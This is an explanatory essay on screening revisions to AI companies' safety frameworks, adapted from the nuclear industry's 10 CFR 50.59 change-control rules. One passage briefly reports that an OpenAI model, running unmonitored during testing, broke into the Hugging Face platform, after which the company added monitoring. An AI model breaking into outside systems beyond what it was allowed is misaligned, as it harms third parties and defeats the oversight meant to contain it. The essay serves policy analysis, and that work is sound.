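# Designing a screening test for revisions to frontier AI safety frameworks

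## What AI safety frameworks promise and why their revisions need sorting

An AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The frameworks focus on large dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or the ability to break into well-defended computer systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and twelve developers have now published frameworks. These began as voluntary promises, but the European Union and California have since attached legal duties to them.

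Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework in under three years. Some revisions correct a cross-reference or clarify a definition, while others remove a promise that outsiders had relied on. A screening test would let the routine edits through and send the rest to someone outside the company.

### One chain, from threshold to decision

The core of a framework is a chain of promises. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 to February 2026 is a full example. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reprints many of the policy's clauses from a collection of framework versions assembled at the Oxford Internet Institute.

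The chain starts with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could seriously help someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic promised to comprehensively assess any new model that was well ahead of the last one assessed. The company defined this as a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also promised an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

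A model that crossed the threshold needed safeguards at AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers it planned against misuse: access controls tailored to the type of customer, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and quick fixes for newly found ways around the other layers. A separate security standard was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

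The frameworks also specify what happens if a safeguard is missing. Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it had the ASL-3 measures in place. If a model still in training was as capable as one that needed the security standard, the company would pause training until it met that standard. In the most extreme case, it promised to delete the weights.

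Finally, a framework assigns decisions to particular people. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, could together approve interim measures that were faster or simpler than the standard, provided these gave the same level of assurance.

Weakening any one part of a framework weakens the whole. If the developer raises the threshold, the safeguards clause may never apply, even if its wording stays the same. If the developer tests less often, a model may cross the threshold unnoticed. And if the people in charge can accept substitutes at their own discretion, even a strict safeguards clause binds them only as much as they choose. A reader who checks only the safeguards in a new version can therefore miss most of what matters. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026.

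OpenAI recently went through a similar sequence in public. In 2026, after evaluating a forthcoming model, Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a capability at the Critical level of its framework. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. *Path to Astra* reports that the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards.

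### The versions so far

The main versions from six developers are these.

| Developer | Document | Versions and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023); 2.0 (15 October 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 February 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023); 2 (15 April 2025); rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
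| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 February 2025); 3.0 (22 September 2025); 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 February 2025); 2 (7 April 2026) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 February 2025); second version (February 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, later Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Drafts (10 and 20 February 2025); first full version (20 August 2025); renamed version (30 December 2025); update (30 June 2026) |

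The newest document in Zhu's collection dates from July 2026, so these dates might not include a revision from that autumn. OpenAI appears not to have replaced the second version of its framework by early December.

Version numbers do not capture every change. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with an altered version at the same address or under the same label, without giving it a new number. Most of the changes were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta changed the sentence that defines which models its framework covers. "Revision" therefore has to mean any change to the text, whether or not the version number changes.

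A commitment is one statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly the developer is bound, what it discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "we will pause" with "we may pause" is material, but renumbering the paragraph is not. A weakening is a material change that makes a commitment less binding, including deleting it or moving it to a less binding document. Moving a commitment has become easier now that some developers keep companion papers beside the framework. In May 2026, for instance, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws.

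### Learning or loosening

Frameworks have to change. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own policy. OpenAI has since pointed out that it first published the framework well before models approached the capabilities it describes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that no current framework will stay fit for purpose and that the industry should not settle on one approach too early.

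The wording of a revision doesn't always show whether a company has learned from experience or loosened a commitment. Anthropic's change to its evaluation schedule could be read either way. In its first year under the policy, the company finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the delay had given its staff time to draw out the model's abilities more fully and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. This may well be right, since a rushed test that underestimates a model has little value. But a dangerous capability could now go unnoticed for up to twice as long, and the company had relaxed a deadline soon after missing it.

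A company that revises its own safety framework gains from looser rules because safeguards are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. It announced that it was rewriting the framework on the same day it disclosed those costs. The new version could turn out stricter, and there is some reason to expect this, since OpenAI added the monitoring after one of its models, running unmonitored during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI will be redefining the Critical threshold while it has a model at that threshold.

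Keeping an old rule can also do harm by distorting the reporting that the rule depends on. Anthropic argued in 2026 that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund largely accept the company's case for change, but they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

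The fullest study of what the documents contain is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It scores the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each of the 780 resulting scores is supported by quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is in practices that some competitor already promises.

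The percentages call for some caution because they measure what developers have put in writing, which may differ from what they do, and because the benchmark comes from an earlier paper with several of the same authors. Stelling and colleagues also say that low scores may be natural in so young a field.

Separately from the scores, they looked at how frameworks had changed and found commitments that had lost strength or detail with no clear justification. They conclude that without change logs and reasons, outsiders "cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening". Zhu notes that the study itemised changes for only two developers, which is thin support for a claim about the whole industry. But in Zhu's own later count, about three in four of the traced changes to existing commitments made them less binding. A change log does not solve the problem by itself, because the developer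 writes that too. When OpenAI published the second version of its framework with a log attached, the blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the log was incomplete.

### Two ways to be wrong

A screening test can fail by passing a harmful change, which then weakens the framework without outside review. It can also fail by delaying a harmless change.

If a harmful change passes screening, the damage is slow to appear. Raising a threshold makes no difference until a model reaches the old one, which may take years, and by then the looser text has become the standard. As Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current version will treat every unnoticed change as part of the baseline.

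Long reviews delay useful corrections. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research after readers noticed that the version 3.0 text had two possible meanings. A long review would have left the ambiguous wording in force in the meantime. Reviewing every edit may also give developers a reason to write vague commitments that never need editing.

How far the test should lean toward caution depends on how these costs compare. Let *p* be the chance that a change is harmful, *H* the cost of passing a harmful change and *D* the cost of delaying a harmless one. Letting the change through has an expected cost of *pH*, and sending it to review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, on the generous assumption that reviewers catch every harmful change that reaches them. Review is then the better choice whenever

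*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If passing a harmful change is twenty times as bad as a needless delay, any change with more than about a 5% chance of being harmful should go to review. The figure of twenty is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the harm from either mistake for a safety framework. But if passing a harmful change is much worse than a needless delay, a change should go to review long before anyone can show that it is probably harmful.

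That is a reason to split the test into two stages. The first, the screen, identifies changes that could be adverse. Doubtful changes should go on to the second stage, where harmless ones can be cleared, because no later step will catch a harmful change that the screen misses. The second stage, the evaluation, determines how large the adverse effect is and who must approve the change. Quick impressions are a poor basis for that judgement. Williams and Freund reacted badly to Anthropic's version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it, though they kept several of their objections.

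The proposed test is modeled on how licensed industries, chiefly US nuclear power, control changes. The first step is to list everything the revision changes. Each change is then screened with four questions: whether it makes a dangerous capability more likely to go undetected, whether it shrinks the safety buffer (the distance between the dangerous level and the lower warning threshold that starts the response), whether it weakens a required safeguard, and whether it shifts decision-making authority or outside scrutiny. A change that raises any of these concerns goes on to the evaluation stage. That stage has further rules for offsets, which are improvements elsewhere in the revision that the developer offers as compensation, and for miscalibration claims, which are arguments that a commitment was set at the wrong level to begin with. The last part of the test sets out when a change needs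 review by a body that the developer does not control.

No developer or regulator appears to use a screening test for revisions today. Developers characterize their own revisions. Anthropic, for example, described version 2.2 of its framework as "a minor revision". That version removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The description may be fair, but Anthropic was judging its own change. It also publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, which show every edit but do not sort the edits by importance. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and Zhu's coding scheme sorts changes by direction once they are public. California and the EU ask developers to report and explain their revisions.

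## How nuclear plants screen changes and what the AI test borrows

Engineers at American nuclear plants regularly replace valves, rewrite start-up procedures and rearrange shifts. Operators can make many of these changes without advance approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, under a regulation that dates from 1962, 10 CFR 50.59. The current text is *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

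The operator decides for itself whether a change needs the NRC's approval, much as an AI developer decides how to describe a revision. But the operator has to apply written criteria, keep its reasons on file and show them to inspectors.

US nuclear plant operators screen each change against the plant's final safety analysis report, or safety report for short. It describes the plant's equipment, the accidents the plant must withstand and the calculations showing that it can. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the report before granting the licence, and the operator must keep it up to date.

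Most operators follow NEI 96-07, a manual for the rule from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry trade association. In its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), the NRC accepted the manual as a way to comply. NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the final draft from nine months earlier, assumes that the operator's engineers have already concluded that a change is safe. They then evaluate whether the NRC must review it too, and a safe change can still need approval.

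### From applicability to the written record

The operator starts by checking whether the rule applies. If a change would alter the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence, the operator must apply for a licence amendment and can skip the remaining steps. Some other changes fall under more specific regulations, such as those for security and emergency plans. Maintenance has its own rule, which also covers temporary alterations that support it and last less than 90 days. Editorial corrections to the safety report, such as relabelling a valve on a drawing, are also excluded at this step.

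The operator then screens the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a design function, roughly a job that the safety report relies on some piece of equipment to do. The operator also asks whether the change could adversely affect how the plant performs or controls that function, or any analysis showing that the function will work. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments*, draft guidance for inspectors from 2000, counts a change as adverse if it reduces the equipment's capability, performance, qualification or reliability. A change that goes outside the range covered by existing analyses is also adverse. If the operator cannot tell whether a change is adverse, it goes on to the evaluation.

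In NEI's examples, small differences determine whether a change needs evaluation beyond the screen. If the safety report describes eight sequences for starting the reactor, an operator can consolidate them without an evaluation as long as the plant starts up the same way, but it has to evaluate the change if it drops a sequence. New bolts for a pressure-relief disk need no evaluation if they are as strong as the old ones. Removing the lock from a valve that the report describes as locked shut does need one, even if the valve stays shut, because the plant now depends on a procedure instead of a lock.

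A change can also have indirect effects. Adding heat load to a heat exchanger with no safety role may leave too little cooling for safety equipment. The NRC warns its inspectors that a word search of the safety report can miss such connections.

In the evaluation, the operator tests the change against eight criteria. In plain words, would the change:

1. make an accident covered by the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
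2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the radiation dose from an accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction;
5. make possible a different type of accident from any in the report;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
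7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, namely the fuel cladding, the reactor's coolant system and the containment;
8. depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to establish the plant's safety?

If any answer is "yes", the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. The operator cannot offset a loss on one criterion with an improvement on another.

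If every answer is "no", the operator may go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation giving its reasons. It keeps records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation. When a change stops at the screen, NEI advises the operator to document why, but the operator does not have to report the change under this rule.

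### Why the screen ignores the size of an effect

The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a chapter of its inspection manual, repeats the principle from NEI 96-07 that the size of an adverse effect doesn't matter at the screening stage. A change that slightly reduces pump capacity goes on to the evaluation, just as one that greatly reduces it does.

The operator can work this way because a change with no adverse effect cannot make an accident more frequent or a dose larger. NEI went further in comments from 2000, arguing that a change cannot meet any of the criteria if it does not affect a design function, how the plant performs that function or the analysis behind it, so evaluating the change would waste effort. Screening by direction alone can therefore clear many harmless changes without letting through one that needs approval, provided the screener judges the direction correctly.

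The size of an adverse effect is harder to judge. Whether a 2% loss of water flow matters depends on how much flow the accident analysis requires, what other equipment shares the load and how close the plant already is to a limit. Working that out takes the full safety analysis, and it belongs in the evaluation, where the operator has to record its reasons and report them. If screeners could clear "small" adverse effects, they would be making the evaluation's central judgement without doing its analysis, and the change would never appear in the periodic report.

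Methods of analysis get even less leeway. Under NEI's guidelines, a new or revised method generally goes to the evaluation regardless of how it changes the result. Without an amendment, the operator may then adjust part of an existing method if the results are more cautious or essentially the same, but may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended use.

### How the rule came to allow "minimal" increases

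The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that announced the revised rule, reprints the pre-1999 wording, which set a much lower threshold for review. A change needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", if it might create a new type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced a "margin of safety". Under that rule, any such change was an "unreviewed safety question".

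Much of the trouble came from the phrase "may be increased". Literally, it covers any increase, however small, and perhaps any increase that nobody can rule out. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, confirmed that the NRC's staff read it that way. Thompson, then the agency's acting executive director for operations, wrote that uncertainty about whether an accident had become more likely was enough to require approval, as was any rise in radiation dose above the figure in the safety report.

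Many operators were following the industry's looser 1989 guidance, which in some cases let them exceed that figure without asking the NRC. The NRC staff thought the guidance was generally sound but found that it conflicted with the rule on this point, and warned that operators who followed the guidance could face enforcement action. The disagreement was old. The NRC's *Minutes of Workshop on 10 CFR 50.59* record an August 1989 meeting at which the NRC and the industry discussed what the rule's phrases meant. The disagreement became pressing in 1995, after the NRC recognised that the operator of Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been refuelling it in a way that its safety report did not cover.

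The strict reading also had drawbacks. According to NEI, operators prepared amendment requests for many changes with little or no impact on the plant, and withdrew some beneficial changes once they learned they would need an amendment. NEI represents the operators, but Thompson also conceded that the process could be burdensome for changes with little true safety significance, and raised the option of permitting negligible increases. In March 1998 the agency's commissioners directed the staff to write a rule that allowed "minimal increases". The final rule, issued in October 1999, also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", which had led people to confuse the need for approval with a judgment about safety.

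The NRC justified the allowance by citing the margin in its original approvals. Its reviewers had sorted accidents into broad frequency classes, such as "likely to occur once during the life of the plant", and had set dose limits cautiously, so a small enough increase would not have changed their decision to license the plant.

Whether an increase in likelihood is "minimal" is a matter of judgement, and the NRC does not require a calculation. It asks for an amendment only if the increase is discernible and attributable to the change. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent class always needs approval, but an increase can be more than minimal even if the accident stays in the same class.

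For radiation dose there is a formula. Let *d* be the dose now calculated for an accident, *d′* the dose after the change, *L* the regulatory limit and *G* the guideline from the handbook that NRC reviewers use. The increase is minimal if

*d′* − *d* ≤ 0.1 × (*L* − *d*) and *d′* ≤ *G*.

The closer a nuclear plant is to a radiation dose limit, the less it may increase the dose without the NRC's approval. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant change raises the dose from a fuel-handling accident from 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to 70. The limit is 300 rem, so the plant may add a tenth of the remaining 250, or 25 rem. The increase of 20 therefore counts as minimal, and the new dose is still below the guideline of 75. In another example, the dose to control-room staff rises from 4 rem to 4.5 against a limit of 5. The plant may add only 0.1 rem, so the operator needs a license amendment.

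Small increases can still add up, because each change the operator clears becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Seven increases of the maximum size would use up more than half of the original gap to the limit. The guideline value stops this drift, often well before then.

The standard may soon loosen. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would let operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase in likelihood is no more than minimal. Under the 2021 manual, inspectors are not to accept a plant's overall risk figures as the basis for that finding. The proposed rule would also let operators change some methods of analysis without review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their models. Comments were due by 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*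 (Nuclear News, 2026). The proposal appears to have still been pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same executive order.

### One change through both stages

NEI describes a plant that wants to move from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts. Operators inspect the plant in the middle of each shift, and under the new schedule these rounds would happen every six hours instead of every four. The safety report assumes that a break in a high-energy pipe, one that carries hot or high-pressure fluid, could go undetected for four hours before someone finds it on a round.

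Suppose the technical specifications do not mention the rounds and no other regulation governs them, so the rule applies. At the screen, the operator notes that staff may now take longer to perform an action that the safety analysis relies on. That effect is adverse, so the change goes on to the evaluation without anyone having to decide yet whether two hours matter.

NEI's example stops there, and the rest of this one is invented. Less frequent rounds do not make pipes break more often, so the accident frequency stays the same. But two more hours of steam could disable nearby safety equipment that the designers had qualified for four hours. If the equipment still meets its design requirements after six hours, any increase in the likelihood of a malfunction is minimal.

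The operator then recalculates the dose. Suppose it rises from 20 rem to 24, with a limit of 300 and a guideline of 30. The allowed increase is a tenth of the difference between the original dose and the limit, or 28 rem. The 4 rem increase is within that allowance and the new dose is below the guideline, so the increase is minimal. A rise to 33 rem would also fit within the allowance, but it would exceed the guideline and require an amendment.

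The pipe break is already in the safety report, so the longer shifts do not create a new type of accident. They could create a malfunction with a new result if water reached a room that stayed dry in the four-hour analysis. The change does not alter any barrier limit. Replacing four hours with six in the old calculation changes an input, which the NRC distinguishes from changing the method. If the operator had to adopt a more forgiving calculation to keep the calculated dose down, the NRC would no longer treat the increase as minimal.

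If the change passes all eight criteria, the operator files its written evaluation, introduces the new shifts and includes them in its next report to the NRC. Otherwise it keeps the old shifts until it has an amendment.

Anthropic made the same kind of change when it lengthened the interval between model evaluations from three months to six, since in both cases a hazard could go unnoticed for longer. A screen based on the direction of a change would have flagged this immediately. The company's reasons for the longer interval would then have been considered in the evaluation of the change.

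### From eight criteria to four questions

The table below is a proposal for carrying the nuclear criteria over to safety frameworks.

| Nuclear criterion | Screening question for a framework | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an accident or malfunction (1, 2) | Detection: could a dangerous capability more easily go unnoticed? Safeguard: could a required safeguard more easily fail? | Close. In both settings the concern is a higher chance of failure. |
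| Consequences of an accident or malfunction (3, 4) | Safeguard: could more harm follow if someone misuses or steals the model? | Close, though the harm has no single unit comparable to radiation dose. |
| New type of accident, or malfunction with a new result (5, 6) | None of its own. The detection and safeguard questions catch part of it, for instance when a revision drops a category of attacker. | Weak. New dangers come mainly from new models, which can appear without any edit to the framework. |
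| Design limit for a barrier (7) | Buffer: does the distance between the warning threshold and the dangerous level shrink? | Partial. Barrier limits are engineering values, while many capability thresholds are descriptions in prose. The old "margin of safety" criterion is a nearer relative. |
| Method of evaluation (8) | Detection: has the developer changed how it tests for a capability or interprets the results? | Close. A new method can alter the finding while the model stays the same. |
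| No counterpart | Authority: does the revision shift who decides, or what outsiders can see? | None. The nuclear rule leaves most changes to organisation charts and management procedures to other controls. |

NEI's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024) is a precedent for rewriting the criteria to suit a different kind of safety case. It keeps the logic of 10 CFR 50.59 but sets out nine criteria for new reactor designs whose safety case rests on calculated risk. Those reactors still have a licence, a safety report and the NRC, whereas an AI test must work without any of these.

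A framework is not based on an approved safety report. Comparing a revision with the previous version shows whether the developer has loosened a commitment, but the previous version may have been inadequate. The lack of an approved baseline also weakens the case for a "minimal" allowance. The NRC could tolerate small increases because its reviewers had built caution into the original limits, and no outside body has done that for a capability threshold. Borrowing the standard for likelihood, which counts an increase only if it is discernible, is safer for an AI test than borrowing a fixed percentage.

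Developers also have few measured probabilities, so they could not apply anything like the dose formula to most commitments. Nuclear operators may also judge likelihood without calculations, so this matters less than it might seem. Without calculations, though, the written grounds are more important, because a reviewer cannot simply check the arithmetic.

The two processes differ most at the last step. A nuclear operator whose proposed change meets any criterion must get NRC approval before making it, while an AI developer usually has no regulator whose approval it needs. The duties in California and the EU to report and explain revisions are more like the operator's periodic report than the licence amendment. Unless a law requires approval in advance, external review of a framework revision will depend on the developer agreeing to it.

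## Listing every change to a commitment

Reviewers apply the screen's four questions to one change at a time, so they cannot catch a change that nobody has listed. A nuclear operator knows what it is changing because one of its engineers proposed the change, but the reader of a revised safety framework has two long documents and perhaps a revision account, the developer's own statement of what changed. The reader should list the changes by comparing the old and new documents, then use any account to check the list and understand the developer's reasons. Past accounts have left out too much to be used in place of that comparison.

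Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) contains a written procedure for comparing two versions. Zhu designed it to measure how openly developers report their changes, but it also suits a screening test.

### From two documents to one list

The screener first splits the old version into commitments. Zhu looks for sentences whose subject is the developer, or a named role inside the company, and whose verb commits that subject to something. Statements in the plain present ("we test every model") and conditional promises both count. Zhu leaves out definitions, descriptions of risks, other parties' duties and reports of past tests. A screener should apply the exclusion for definitions narrowly, because many capability thresholds, which Zhu does trace, are definitions.

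Next, for each old commitment, the screener looks for the passage in the new version that covers the same subject. The passages still match if the section number or wording has changed. The screener starts from the old text because deleted commitments don't appear in the new version. The screener then goes through the new version to find commitments that weren't in the old one.

Each commitment then gets one of six labels: kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means the commitment survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. If a commitment becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu labels it weakened and flags it as mixed. This applied to 54 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments.

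The screener compares the two wordings on six dimensions to decide whether a change is material. The disclosure example below is invented, and the others come from Zhu's collection.

| Dimension | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, risks or activities the commitment covers | OpenAI added a footnote that ordinarily spares models derived from one below its High threshold any extra safety measures |
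| Threshold or trigger | The result or date that sets off the duty | Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Actor | Who must act, including outsiders | xAI replaced a commitment to external testing of its safeguards |
| Strength | How firmly the verb binds | A safety case that "will be updated" became one that "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
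| Disclosure | What the developer reveals, and to whom | A promise to publish test results becomes a promise to publish a summary |
| Consequence | What must follow from a result | Meta changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

Zhu ranks the strength of commitment wording on four levels. "Must", "will", "commit to" and the plain present are the strongest, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, because the developer had guaranteed everything the list named. If the list begins with "for example", the items only illustrate the commitment.

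### One clause through the procedure

In its first framework, from February 2025, Microsoft promised "an explicit discussion" every six months on how the framework might need to improve. In the February 2026 version, the discussion happens "at least every twelve months".

Microsoft is the subject and the verb is "will", so this is a commitment. The new version has a sentence on the same topic, so Microsoft has not removed the commitment. The scope, actor and strength are the same, and the sentence never covered disclosure or the consequence of a result. The trigger has changed, because the longest permitted gap between discussions has doubled. "At least" allows Microsoft to meet more often, but so did the old wording. The change is therefore material, and the label is "weakened".

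Microsoft's changelog describes this change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers can tell from this that the schedule changed, but not whether the interval became longer or shorter. California and the EU both require a yearly review, so Microsoft seems to have lengthened its own interval to match. The list only has to record the change, even though it may well be harmless. The finished row contains the old and new wording, the label, the dimension, the developer's explanation and the reason for the coding.

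Other matches are harder. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer has the sentence that set out when a model needed a new comprehensive assessment, so the first round of coding labelled the commitment "removed". Zhu later decided that a new schedule of risk reports, every three to six months, was its successor, and changed the label to "weakened". The difference hardly matters for the screen, since both labels are adverse, but wrongly matching a removed commitment to new text and labelling it "kept" would be much worse.

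### How much developers leave out

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. For each material change, the study asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change, it is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent. With *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

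strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*  
lenient rate = *S* / *M*

xAI published no account of its four revisions, so they have no rate. The other eight pairs contain 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. The strict rate is thus 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30%.

The 134 partial announcements explain the gap between the two figures. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the twofold figure from its research threshold, it reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reader would know where to look but might expect a stricter threshold.

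These rates depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The 392 changes also include 151 additions, so an unannounced change doesn't always mean a commitment was lost. But on the strict reading, developers failed to announce 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that tightened one. On the lenient reading, the figures are close, at 33% and 30%. Developers were about as likely to mention either kind of change, but less likely to make the direction clear when they had loosened a commitment.

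### Why a marked-up copy beats a changelog

Writing a longer account of the changes does not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words but omits or only partially announces 58 of 86 material changes. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 of its framework is 358 words long and omits or only partially announces 13 of 27. Itemised changelogs had a slightly better strict rate (61%) than prose announcements (70%), but with eight pairs the difference could be chance.

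According to Zhu, the people who intended the changes write the changelog, and they describe the revision by theme, as they understood it. This leaves out individual commitments that changed within a theme. Software that produces a marked-up copy compares the two texts word by word, so it does not depend on what anyone remembers or thinks worth mentioning.

Zhu checked this on one small revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic described two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found five material changes, four weakenings and one addition. The marked-up copy shows all five, as any complete marked-up copy would. Even for a revision this small, the two prose accounts have gaps. They omit a change to when an internal model falls within the scope of a risk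 report, and they don't indicate whether a change to how the company uses internal feedback on those reports strengthens or weakens the commitment.

Readers of a marked-up copy still have to separate editorial changes from substantive ones. In version 3.1, six of the 15 marked passages were editorial. A marked-up copy helps less with a rewrite, where most of the old text is struck out and most of the new text is inserted. Readers then have to match old commitments to new ones by hand. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0, its largest revision.

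The test should ask the developer for a marked-up copy and a list of commitments. The screener can then check that every marked passage either matches a row in the list or is an edit the developer has labelled editorial. If the developer supplies neither document, an outsider with both versions of the framework can produce them.

### How reliable the coding is

A Claude language model coded all 710 rows behind these figures. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Zhu also had the model repeat the whole task three times and gave a sample of 50 rows to two other Claude models.

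The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between coders and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, anything below 0.667 is too weak even for tentative conclusions.

| Question | The three repeats, against each other | Two other models, against Zhu's final codes |
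|---|---|---|
| Is the change material? | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| Which of the six labels applies? | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Did the developer announce it? (rows where the question arises) | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

Agreement on announcement is weak because coders disagree about where a partial announcement becomes a full one. This affects the lenient rate more than the strict rate. When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows after the repeats, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%, so the 30% figure is less reliable than the 64% figure.

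The screen depends on the answers to the first two questions, where agreement is high, and not on whether the developer announced the change. But no human coded the material independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. The model coders all came from Anthropic, whose own revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. Related models may make the same mistakes, which agreement between them would not reveal. In the last review, Zhu corrected nine decisions about whether a change was material, and in eight of them the previous step had treated the change as immaterial. This suggests that the coding tended toward missing material changes, the more serious error for a screen.

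An AI model can also screen a change against the wrong questions. In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, a slide deck hosted by the NRC, Fox describes asking Claude Opus 4.1 to screen a nuclear plant event under 50.59, the rule on changes. The model listed four screening questions, but by Fox's count NEI's manual has two, and the model had mixed in criteria from a different step. The output is plausible because its questions cover adverse effects on design functions, as a real screening does, so an engineer who did not know the manual could easily accept it.

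Opus 4.1 is an older model. Fox also runs Nuclearn, a company that sells AI tools to nuclear plants, so the example also promotes its products. The proposed remedy is still sensible. Fox splits the work into narrow tasks and adds steps in which the system checks and challenges its own analysis. Deciding whether the rule applies takes more than 80 model calls. Fox rates this approach as ready for screening but considers the full evaluation difficult to automate.

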